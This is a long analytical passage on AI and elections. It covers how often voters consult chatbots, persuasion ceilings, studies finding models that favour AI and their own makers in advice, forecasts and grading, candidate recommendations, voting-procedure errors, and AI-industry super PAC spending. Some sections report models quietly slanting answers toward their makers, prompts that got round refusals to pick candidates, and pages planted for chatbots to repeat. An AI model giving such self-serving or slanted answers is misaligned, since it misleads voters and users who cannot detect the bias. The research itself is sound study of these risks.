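The experimenters paid people to talk to an AI system, but outside the laboratory people have to want to do so. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of American adults had used chatbots to get election information. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October, shortly before the midterm elections. Most of the 8 percent had asked about candidates or issues.

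The National Conference on Citizenship, working with researchers from the Carter Center, found a much higher figure, according to Lebanon24's Arabic-language report *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*. It found that 25 percent of Americans had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor, up from 14 percent two weeks earlier, and that as many as 40 percent had used AI for at least one election task.

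The wording alone doesn't explain a gap this size. The 25 percent refers to one kind of election information, while Pew's 8 percent covers all kinds, so the 25 should if anything be the smaller number. People may remember more uses when a questionnaire names particular tasks, which would raise the Conference's figure. Pew also usually questions a panel that it recruits by random sampling; if the Conference relied on people who volunteer for online surveys, it probably reached heavier users of chatbots. Interest does rise before an election, but a jump from 14 to 25 percent in two weeks more likely reflects a difference between the samples than a change in the country. For now, 8 percent is the safer estimate and 25 percent a reasonable high one.

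Estimates of how many people use chatbots for politics vary with the question asked. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 56 percent never used chatbots to learn about politics, leaving 44 percent who did so at least occasionally. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), a newsletter post based on a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, reported that 15 percent planned to ask chatbots for political information. Far more people encounter AI without looking for it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found that 60 percent of Americans read the AI summaries in search results, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). However, reading a summary above a list of links is very different from 14 minutes of argument, and the experiments don't measure the effect of these summaries.

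Campaigns can also start the conversation. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a person usually writes the first text message, and an AI system takes over if the recipient answers. By July, one firm, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the firm's totals had risen to more than 3 million texts and more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts.

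The firm also claims that 5 to 10 percent of people reply, which implies at least 125,000 replies by July. That fits its own lower count of conversations if "conversation" means a long one. A partner in the firm told KERA News that 10 to 20 percent of those who reply go on for ten texts or more, or between 12,500 and 50,000 people. So around one text in a hundred leads to anything like the exchanges in the experiments, and these are the firm's own numbers, which it has every reason to make look good.

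### Multiplying reach by effect

These figures give a rough ceiling on how far one round of persuasive conversations could move an electorate. If every conversation worked as well as those in the experiments and pushed the same way, the average shift in opinion would equal the share of voters who had such a conversation multiplied by the average effect on each of them. If 25 percent of voters had one, average opinion would immediately move by 0.25 × 12.9, or about 3.2 points. Ten months later, the shift would be 0.25 × 1.9, or about 0.5 points.

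In the region, 54,000 voters oppose the proposal, and the vendor needs 4,001 of them to switch to supporting it. The last column of the table shows how many would switch at each reach if the experiments' 48 percent held there.

| Reach | Average shift at once (points) | After ten months (points) | Opponents won over in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 percent (campaign texts) | 0.15 | 0.02 | about 300 |
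| 8 percent (Pew) | 1.0 | 0.15 | about 2,100 |
| 25 percent (National Conference on Citizenship) | 3.2 | 0.5 | about 6,500 |
| 50 percent (the vendor's assistant) | 6.5 | 0.95 | about 13,000 |

The middle columns show points of agreement on a 0 to 100 scale, not percentages of the vote. A shift of 3.2 points therefore can't be compared with the 4 points that separate the region's 46 percent support from a majority to predict whether the vendor would lose. A voter who moves from 5 to 25 still votes No, while one who moves from 49 to 51 changes sides. How many votes a given shift produces depends on how many people started near the middle.

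The last column is a closer measure of votes, and on its figures the vendor wins if about 15 percent of the region's voters have the conversation. But it overstates the vendor's gains, because some of the opponents in the experiments would have crossed the middle with any partner. If only the AI systems' margin over human persuaders counts, which was 16.5 percentage points among initial opponents, a reach of 25 percent wins over about 2,200 people and the vendor loses. A reach of 50 percent wins over about 4,450, and the vendor narrowly wins. Timing also matters, because if conversions decayed in proportion to the average effect, even the 13,000 would shrink to about 1,900 after ten months.

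The ceiling's most generous assumption is that every conversation pushes the same way, as it might if a vendor decided to campaign through its assistant with every user who asks. Most people who ask a chatbot about an election are not talking to a system instructed to persuade them. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) follows a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote and offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, thinks chatbots may select material that reinforces the way a user already leans. If he is right, voters on both sides become surer of their positions, and the net effect on a referendum could be close to zero. Ordinary chatbot answers may still lean in one direction,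 depending on their content.

### Reasons to expect less

Actual effects may be far below even this ceiling. Many people predicted that AI would cause a disaster in the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed those elections and concluded that they and others had found little sign of one. They explain this mainly with older research on why mass persuasion is hard.

One obstacle to persuasion is that voters already ignore hundreds of messages, and making messages cheaper to write doesn't make voters read more of them. Voters' existing views are another obstacle. Party loyalty often forms early in life and affects how people take in everything that comes later, and people seek out sources they agree with. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in American general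 elections at zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Reaching a voter with a conversation also currently costs more than reaching her with a conventional advertisement, and the volunteers in laboratory studies were paid to take part in theirs.

The evidence on exposure is strong for campaigns that approach strangers. In 2024 an Ohio congressional candidate tried an AI telephone canvasser. It made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, and nearly everyone hung up within seconds, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't*. The text-message figures are similar but less extreme. But the argument applies poorly to the region, where users come to the vendor's assistant of their own accord and an extra answer about the referendum costs the vendor almost nothing.

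The evidence on existing attitudes has a similar limit. Voters are hardest to persuade in general elections between two parties, and they have fewer loyalties to guide them in a referendum on a new kind of institution. The Canadian, Polish and Massachusetts results suggest that effects are larger where opinions are less fixed.

Simon and Altay were also reassured by the idea that AI systems persuade best when the facts support their case. In one experiment they cite, an AI system reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in a true one. They acknowledged that a system could select facts to support a dubious case. The 2026 experiments seem to weaken this reassurance, since participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and false claims were associated with as much opinion change as true ones.

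Voters may also punish campaigns for using AI at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign contacted them about an issue they cared about. The campaign wanted either to inform or to persuade them, using either a person or an AI chatbot. In both countries, people judged contact by AI to be less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to decide. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. Open attempts to persuade had similar negative effects, whether they came from a person or a chatbot.

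These are reactions to an imagined encounter that the researchers described in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues note that other research has not found that labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. People can apparently resent a message and still come to agree with it, so the penalty falls mainly on the sender's reputation, and only if voters find out about the AI. Campaigns seem to have reached the same conclusion, since firms that sell AI texting told KERA News that their clients are reluctant to go public about using it. A vendor whose assistant answers users' questions runs less risk than a campaign that sends unsolicited texts, though a vendor exposed as having slanted those answers might lose more.

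### Reasons to expect more

The ceiling is based on one conversation per voter. But about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*. Nobody yet knows whether later conversations add to the effect of the first, only restore what has worn off, or do very little. If they only restore it, a vendor with daily users could maintain the immediate effect until polling day, and the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would not protect the region. Research on advertising, including the 754 advertisements, gives reason to doubt that repetition adds much, but an advertisement, unlike a chatbot, can't answer an objection that the voter raised last time.

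Small effects can also decide close votes. The campaign texts in the table would win over only about 300 of the region's opponents, but that is enough to reverse a result of 49,800 votes to 50,200. Mandates often rest on margins of this kind. Even if the sceptics are right about nearly every election, AI systems could still swing one that authorizes them. This would be very hard to prove afterwards, because an effect of 300 votes is too small for a survey to detect.

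The most serious reply concerns who controls the systems. In an ordinary campaign, persuasion by one side tends to cancel persuasion by the other, and cheap AI might even help a small charity or a residents' group argue on equal terms with richer opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this balance fails when both sides depend on the same supplier, because the supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. The No campaign in the region could hire a system just as persuasive as the vendor's and train it on every weakness of the proposal, but it would still have to find voters willing to talk to that system, while half the electorate kept using the vendor's.

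## What chatbots tell voters about AI, its makers and the candidates

Even if the vendor in the invented region never tells its assistant to campaign for the proposal, the answers may lean one way when people ask ordinary questions, such as whether AI systems save money or whether the assistant's maker is honest. Slant is a consistent lean in answers to users who wanted information rather than a case for one side. Researchers often test for it by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes.

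### Advice that favours AI

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models open-ended questions about what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. Each model ranked its five best options. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place, with an average position of 1.23 where it appeared. Nearly every list about studying or start-ups included it, but only 41 percent of the investment lists did.

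The researchers don't call this bias, because nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list, and studying AI may be good advice for a student. So they also had the models estimate figures that the researchers could check. Using US Department of Labor wage records, they matched 1,002 AI-related jobs with 1,002 others in the same occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. The models overestimated the pay of the AI jobs by 11.0 percent and the pay of the others by 3.5 percent.

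In a follow-up, the researchers gave the models the same job details twice for each of 495 matched pairs, once with an AI-related title and once with an ordinary one. The AI title raised the estimated salary by an average of 10.17 percent. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.66 percent more, so the estimates under AI titles were about 7 percent higher than the actual pay difference justified.

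To test whether this reflects only a general bias towards technology, Trabelsi and colleagues had the models estimate how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes awarded, and compared the errors with those for neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models overestimated the number for AI programmes by about 28 percent more than for the other subjects. All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the credentials experiments.

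The models had no web search and did little or no reasoning before they answered, so a consumer chatbot that looks up the wage may do better. Someone who thinks AI jobs pay well may not want AI to run a hospital budget. The finding still matters for the region because voters will also ask chatbots for estimates about AI that they can't easily check, such as how much the AI administrator would save. An estimate 7 percent too high would seldom decide a vote, but every user who asked would get an error in the same direction.

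### Answers about the maker

A company gains more directly if its models treat the company itself leniently. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested for this in a preregistered experiment with 21 models, three from each of seven companies. They used 25 prompt templates to ask the models about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, mostly from *The New York Times* and the technology forum Hacker News. They then scored how favourable each answer was to the company, and measured how much more favourably models treated their own maker than the other companies.

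Finke and Casper found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own makers' controversies (p < 10⁻⁵ for each), but no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On their scale, 0 means that a model treats its maker and everyone else alike, and 1 means that it is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. The xAI models scored 0.15, which the researchers think understates the effect because no usable product could come anywhere near 1.

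The individual answers are often fairly reasonable. Finke and Casper showed Claude Opus 4.7 a customer's account of waiting more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem and asked how the user should respond. Claude advised keeping the subscription. Grok 4.3 read a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. It recommended no change and counted xAI's handling of the episode in the company's favour. The researchers picked these examples because they leaned unusually far, so most answers leaned less. Even so, a user who saw only one of these examples would have trouble calling it biased. The bias appears only when someone compares thousands of answers, which ordinary users never do.

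Forecasts can shift in the same way. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), users asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst and mentioned that they were thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Only the company's name varied. One person's investment can't affect whether the bubble bursts, so an unbiased forecaster would give the same probability each time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. In another test, the user showed the model a tweet that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely any company was to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) with such models. Claude's answers again favoured Anthropic.

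OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias on either question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias *against* Google, so models don't always favour their makers. OpenAI's models did favour OpenAI when they discussed its controversies, so a model can apparently favour its maker in that kind of discussion without doing so in its forecasts. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse by comparison, and they describe many of the biases as small.

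Claude's answers to the bubble question often included a conflict-of-interest disclosure but rarely an acknowledgment that the estimate was biased. Its answers to the AGI question mostly included neither. A voter who reads "I am made by Anthropic, so bear that in mind" followed by a number will probably think the number has already been corrected for bias.

Betley and colleagues also had AI coding agents grade texts that one model had written but that were labelled as the work of different models. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, gave higher marks to texts labelled as an older Claude model's than to texts labelled as an older OpenAI model's. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two sets of texts. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The region's officials might use an AI system to compare bids for the contract or to judge the first year's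 results, and the system's maker might be one of the bidders.

Finke and Casper consider three explanations for a model's loyalty to its maker but didn't test them. Developers may have intended it, they may have caused it by accident, or the model may have acquired a goal of its own. There is at least one precedent for deliberate instructions. xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's instructions that made it turn away queries that cited sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

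### Opinions about giving AI authority

None of these three studies asked models whether an AI system should hold public power. The closest was one of Finke and Casper's prompts, which asked whether a news story was a reason to regulate the company more. Asked this about a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that an allegation from a competitor was no reason for more regulation, and added that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits over scraped data. An impartial lawyer might well have said the same. The answer is also weak evidence of the model's views on AI regulation in general, because the prompt concerns one company and a model loyal to its maker could still favour strict rules for everybody else.

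Trabelsi and colleagues cite a survey-based study by Bojic and colleagues (2025), in which language models expressed more positive attitudes towards AGI than people did. They also cite work suggesting that models may prefer algorithms to human experts. Betley and colleagues raise the possibility that models with pro-AI values could change people's attitudes to AI, but didn't test this.

A simple, direct test would be to ask each assistant whether the region should let a system move money between hospitals and housing without approval, changing only who would run it: the assistant's own maker, a rival AI company, or an office of human officials. Higher support for the maker's system than for the rival's would be loyalty to the maker. Higher support for the rival's system than for the officials' would be a preference for AI. An assistant could have both biases, and in the region both would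 push it toward supporting its maker's system.

University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from either ordinary ChatGPT or a version with a liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version leaned towards its bias, compared with people who used the ordinary one. The researchers had built that bias in, so it was presumably stronger than the kind developers introduce by accident, but the result shows that party loyalty doesn't protect people completely. A chatbot's slant may also affect a mandate without changing anyone's mind. If a man asks the vendor's assistant to draft his letter to a public consultation and signs it with few changes, officials will read the draft's slant as his opinion.

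### Recommending candidates

The 2026 midterm elections gave researchers a chance to see what chatbots do when someone asks how to vote. Researchers at Yale University recruited about 2,500 adults in 35 states with Senate races, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. All of them used chatbots at least once a week, and in October they questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini about the election in their own way. Most wanted basic facts, but 36 percent asked for help in choosing a candidate. That share applies to regular users who were taking part in a study about elections, and would be far lower among voters in general. (Anthropic, which examined 250,000 conversations with Claude that month, found that 0.51 percent of them concerned elections or voting.)

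When users asked for a recommendation without explaining their views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14 percent of those conversations. When users did explain their views, ChatGPT named a candidate in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent, with Grok and Gemini in between. The Yale team didn't measure whether the recommendations were accurate or politically biased, or whether anyone followed them.

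A Princeton team got a very different figure for ChatGPT, which recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, CITP Blog, 2026). The team had 160 people in five states with close Senate races send scripted questions from their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the vote. In a typical question, the user named the cost of living as the top priority and asked which Senate candidate in Texas to support.

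That question already includes one of the user's priorities, so sharing views can't fully explain Yale's 79 percent. Persistence probably matters more. The Princeton team sent each question on its own, while the Yale participants carried on a conversation. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* supports this. Its reporters posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list of, for example, the most left-leaning candidates, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI supplied lists, and only Gemini still declined. OpenAI may also have tightened its rules between the two university studies, or the teams may have counted different things as a recommendation.

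CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that the Princeton team repeated its experiment with 167 people after the election. The questions were now about whom the user *should have* voted for, and ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat.

| Study | Chatbot | What the user did | How often it named a candidate |
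|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, in Asharq Al-Awsat | Grok | Asked without giving views | 14 percent |
| Yale, in Asharq Al-Awsat | ChatGPT | Explained views in conversation | 79 percent |
| Yale, in Asharq Al-Awsat | Claude | Explained views in conversation | 40 percent |
| Princeton, before the vote, in CITP Blog | ChatGPT | Gave one priority, single question | 0.3 percent |
| Princeton, after the vote, in CITP Blog | ChatGPT | Gave one priority, single question | 5.5 percent |

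ChatGPT's sources also changed. Before the vote, 78 percent of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had integrated into ChatGPT. A week after the vote, none did. The Princeton researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT was reacting to the end of the election or to past-tense wording, and they call their results preliminary. But if ChatGPT's restraint depends on an upcoming vote, it might not apply to a consultation or a citizens' panel, which can give a mandate without a polling day.

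The same team tested whether ChatGPT's memory of past conversations slants its answers. Turning memory on moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale, answers moved at least one point closer to that party 19 percent of the time and at least one point further away 14 percent of the time. After the election the shift was 0.08 standard deviations and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Slants that follow each user's politics largely cancel out across users, unlike a slant towards the chatbot's maker, which goes in the same direction for everyone.

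Models from different companies can differ much more than this. A research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh asked models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 congressional and governors' races. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent. The two agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

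Parikh's team tested the models through the developer interface, and OpenAI objected that this isn't what people experience in ChatGPT. The consumer versions of both chatbots did decline the same question, but Parikh replied that simple prompts got round the refusals and produced largely the same picks. His more worrying point is that a chatbot can help one side without recommending a candidate, by emphasizing one set of issues. When the models searched the web to choose a candidate, ChatGPT more often looked up positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

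Grok also cited X, a social network owned by the same company, in 41 percent of its answers. The equivalent in the region would be an assistant that based its assessments of the AI administrator on its own vendor's records.

These figures come from a few weeks of one election, and companies constantly update the models. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that Adam Berinsky and two colleagues at MIT, who are collecting chatbot answers themselves, thought it was too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias.

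### Factual errors

Chatbots can also harm a vote by getting plain facts wrong. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, had the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR reported that in October, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that might make someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all subjects, 5.1 percent of answers had at least one clear factual error.

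Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting rules, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four (three from Google, and Perplexity) gave such answers about 7 percent of the time on average. In one case, Claude gave Michigan voters registration deadlines later than the real ones.

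Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of their work through the programming interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the interface with the public website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers and was still testing them.

AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a much worse figure from Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in almost 40 percent of election answers. The two groups tested different sets of chatbots, and Forum AI counted any factual error, while Dewey Square counted only "clear" ones. Both have a commercial interest in the subject, since Forum AI is a start-up that evaluates AI models and Dewey Square advises candidates on how they appear in chatbots. They agree that chatbots handle voting procedures badly.

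The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI had become more accurate but often left out the state's official election site, which voters could use to check the answers. ChatGPT mentioned the site in only 39.4 percent of its answers and Google's AI in 55.6 percent.

Errors about deadlines affect only people who trusted the chatbot. These errors make the result less representative of the people who meant to vote, though they don't obviously favour one side.

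### Web pages written for chatbots to repeat

People outside the company can slant a chatbot's answers too. Chatbots draw on both their training text and pages they find when someone asks a question, and campaigns can write material to influence either source. This is called generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of pushing websites up the search rankings.

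Some efforts to change what chatbots say about candidates help voters. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that helps new candidates, built a tool called CampSight that tracks what chatbots tell people about a candidate. Its chief technology officer told Marketplace about a candidate for the board of a transit district near Denver. Chatbot answers often cast doubt on whether the office existed. The candidate got profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. Tim Chambers of Dewey Square advises candidates to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that AI developers use.

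Candidates who publish more, and more readable, material can also gain an advantage in chatbot answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a comparison of answers about two Senate candidates in Georgia. Chatbots cited the Democrat Jon Ossoff more than his Republican rival Mike Collins, partly because Ossoff's campaign pages were easy to read and well annotated. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that when the West Virginia designer spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, the chatbot could describe a sitting senator's votes on immigration in detail but had little on her challenger, who had published less. ChatGPT honestly avoided guessing at the challenger's views, but the comparison was still lopsided.

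Outsiders can plant falsehoods in the same way. In late October a video, probably altered with AI, appeared to show a former student accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. AFP's fact-checkers debunked it and found that it showed signs of a Russian campaign. When the monitoring company NewsGuard asked about the claim, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it. When AFP tried again after the debunking had spread, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Google and Microsoft replied that their systems had corrected themselves as better reporting appeared. That may be true, but such a correction can come too late if a lie is released two days before a vote.

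Chatbots may be easiest to mislead about accusations. Dewey Square's researchers found that chatbots generally turned to less trustworthy websites when users asked about attacks on a candidate. There is usually little reliable writing about a new accusation, so the accuser may have written most of what a chatbot can find.

In all these cases somebody steered the answers without the operator's consent, and possibly without its knowledge. This makes it less safe to assume that any slant in an assistant is its maker's doing. The region's vendor could also use the same method to reach voters who never use its product. Few other people have written about the AI administrator, so if the vendor published clear, well-annotated pages about it, other companies' chatbots would cite them. A careful voter who checked the vendor's assistant against two rivals might then get the vendor's account three times,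 and would notice only if she opened the links.

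## How operators campaign for their own authority or fake support for it

A vendor that slants its assistant's answers, or fills the web with pages for other chatbots to repeat, is paying to change what voters think. Whether this is worth the money depends on the cost of persuasion, which AI lowers. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models mathematically what a governing elite would do as that cost falls.

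### The incentive

In the model, a country chooses between two policies in each period. The elite's preferred policy depends on circumstances that change at random. The elite can enact that policy only if at least half of the public supports it, but it can pay to change the level of support. Small shifts cost little, and the cost rises faster than the size of the shift. The mathematics is the same whether the elite is public-spirited or corrupt.

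Suppose there is only one decision to make. If the policy is worth H to the elite, and moving public support by x costs c(x), the elite will pay for a shift of at most Δ, where c(Δ) = H. It does nothing if most people already agree with it, or if support is more than Δ short of half. Otherwise it pays to raise support just enough to reach half.

For example, let H be 1 and c(x) be 100x², where x is a fraction of the public. Then Δ is 0.1, or ten percentage points. An elite that starts with 46 percent support, as the vendor in the invented region does, spends 0.16 to gain the missing four points and gets a policy worth 1. If it started with 39 percent, it would give up. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, Δ doubles to 20 points, and the elite goes ahead whenever it starts with more than 30 percent. As persuasion gets cheaper, the majority requirement still applies but stops fewer proposals,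 and in this sense public opinion becomes something the elite chooses rather than a limit on it.

An elite that expects more decisions later also has a reason to keep opinion close to an even split instead of building broad, settled support. It may want the opposite policy next time, and a country divided 50 to 50 is easy to tip either way. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves support further from half than it already was, and that support reaches half sooner when persuasion is easier. He calls this a "polarization pull", where polarization means an even split, not hostility between the two sides.

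If two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, a thin majority is easy for the next one to reverse, so the one in power may build a majority too large to undo. At the original persuasion cost in the example, 60 percent support is safe from reversal. At a quarter of that cost, it takes 70 percent, and once the cost falls below 4x², no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, when persuasion costs are very low, rivals end up back at an even split. Competition therefore changes what an elite does with public opinion only while persuasion costs stay fairly high.

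The model leaves out some things that matter for a real campaign. It assumes that only the elite in power can persuade anyone, that its persuasion always works at a known cost, that opinion stays where the elite put it until somebody pays to move it again, and that nobody resents being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the change an AI conversation makes to someone's opinion fades within months, so a real elite would have to keep paying.

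### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Congress can set the rules for AI companies, and people with a stake in those companies spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. They mostly used super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

The two main super PAC networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First formed some months later to oppose it and wants stricter rules. Its backers include Anthropic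 and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the arm from spending the money on elections. The gift may still increase campaign spending, because it frees up more of the money from the nonprofit's other donors. Anthropic favors stricter rules, but critics think it is pushing policies that would benefit its business, according to Citation Needed, which tracks the spending.

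| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

The first two rows come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried just after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. The figures in the last row are Stan's.

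These totals are larger than the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Stan cites from a public tracker. The networks' own totals presumably include races for governor and advertising that doesn't count as spending on a candidate. Committees also pass money to one another before spending it on advertisements. According to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), Leading the Future's Federal Election Commission (FEC) filing up to 14 October shows that it received $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million. Of that, $47 million went to other committees, so adding it to what those committees then spent would count the same dollars twice. The amount received is also well below the $140 million in commitments the group had announced.

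The public can't always see where AI super PACs' money goes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports a complaint by the Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on political money. The complaint alleges that two of Leading the Future's committees each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware companies, which had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

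### The Bores primary and South Carolina

The networks fought hardest over one Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-authored New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models. He lost, and Leading the Future's money may have contributed. But Fortune (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favourite and had $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation over a supporter.

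Beating Bores may have hurt the network more than it helped. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilised advocates of AI safety, and that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Both networks then mostly avoided direct spending in the general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

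Leading the Future's best-known defeat was in South Carolina. Committees tied to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to Stan, or more than $4.1 million, according to NDTV Profit. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

Factors other than AI may explain that result, though several winners read it as a verdict on AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Spending from every industry also did badly. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses FEC filings up to 13 November, only 44 percent of the $3.2 billion that outside groups spent on decided general election races backed the winner. One large Republican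 committee backed winners with 3 percent of its $345 million.

The 41 winners Leading the Future backed are equally weak evidence that its money worked. Most were in safe seats and would probably have won without it.

### Opinion moved the other way

Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good. In early March, The Washington Times (2026) had reported an NBC survey in which 57 percent of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite. The questions and samples differed, so the gap of nine or ten points is only a rough measure of the trend. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it got worse. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count.

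This is weak evidence against the idea that money can manufacture opinion, because the networks hardly tried to change opinions about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) studied more than 300 online video campaigns. Money from Leading the Future paid for an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and for another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Committees on Public First's side likewise backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. None of these advertisements mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most advertisements from the AI committees in the Texas primaries didn't mention it either, when polls already showed that most voters were sceptical of the technology.

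Kunievsky's model doesn't cover what the networks did. They used the opinions voters already held on other subjects to choose who would write the AI rules, instead of paying to change opinion on AI. A Utah voter who supported the candidate because he had stood up to Trump also gave him authority over AI, without having thought about it. Her vote doesn't show what she wants done about AI. This is a different problem from circularity, because the donors didn't produce her opinion.

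At least one group tried to change public opinion directly. Build American AI, a nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, ran a campaign in which agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans, according to a WIRED article excerpted by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of the industry. The White House was also arguing that America had to beat China in AI. A Republican lobbyist quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) said this message "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. That is one lobbyist's judgment after a defeat, and nobody seems to have measured the videos' effect.

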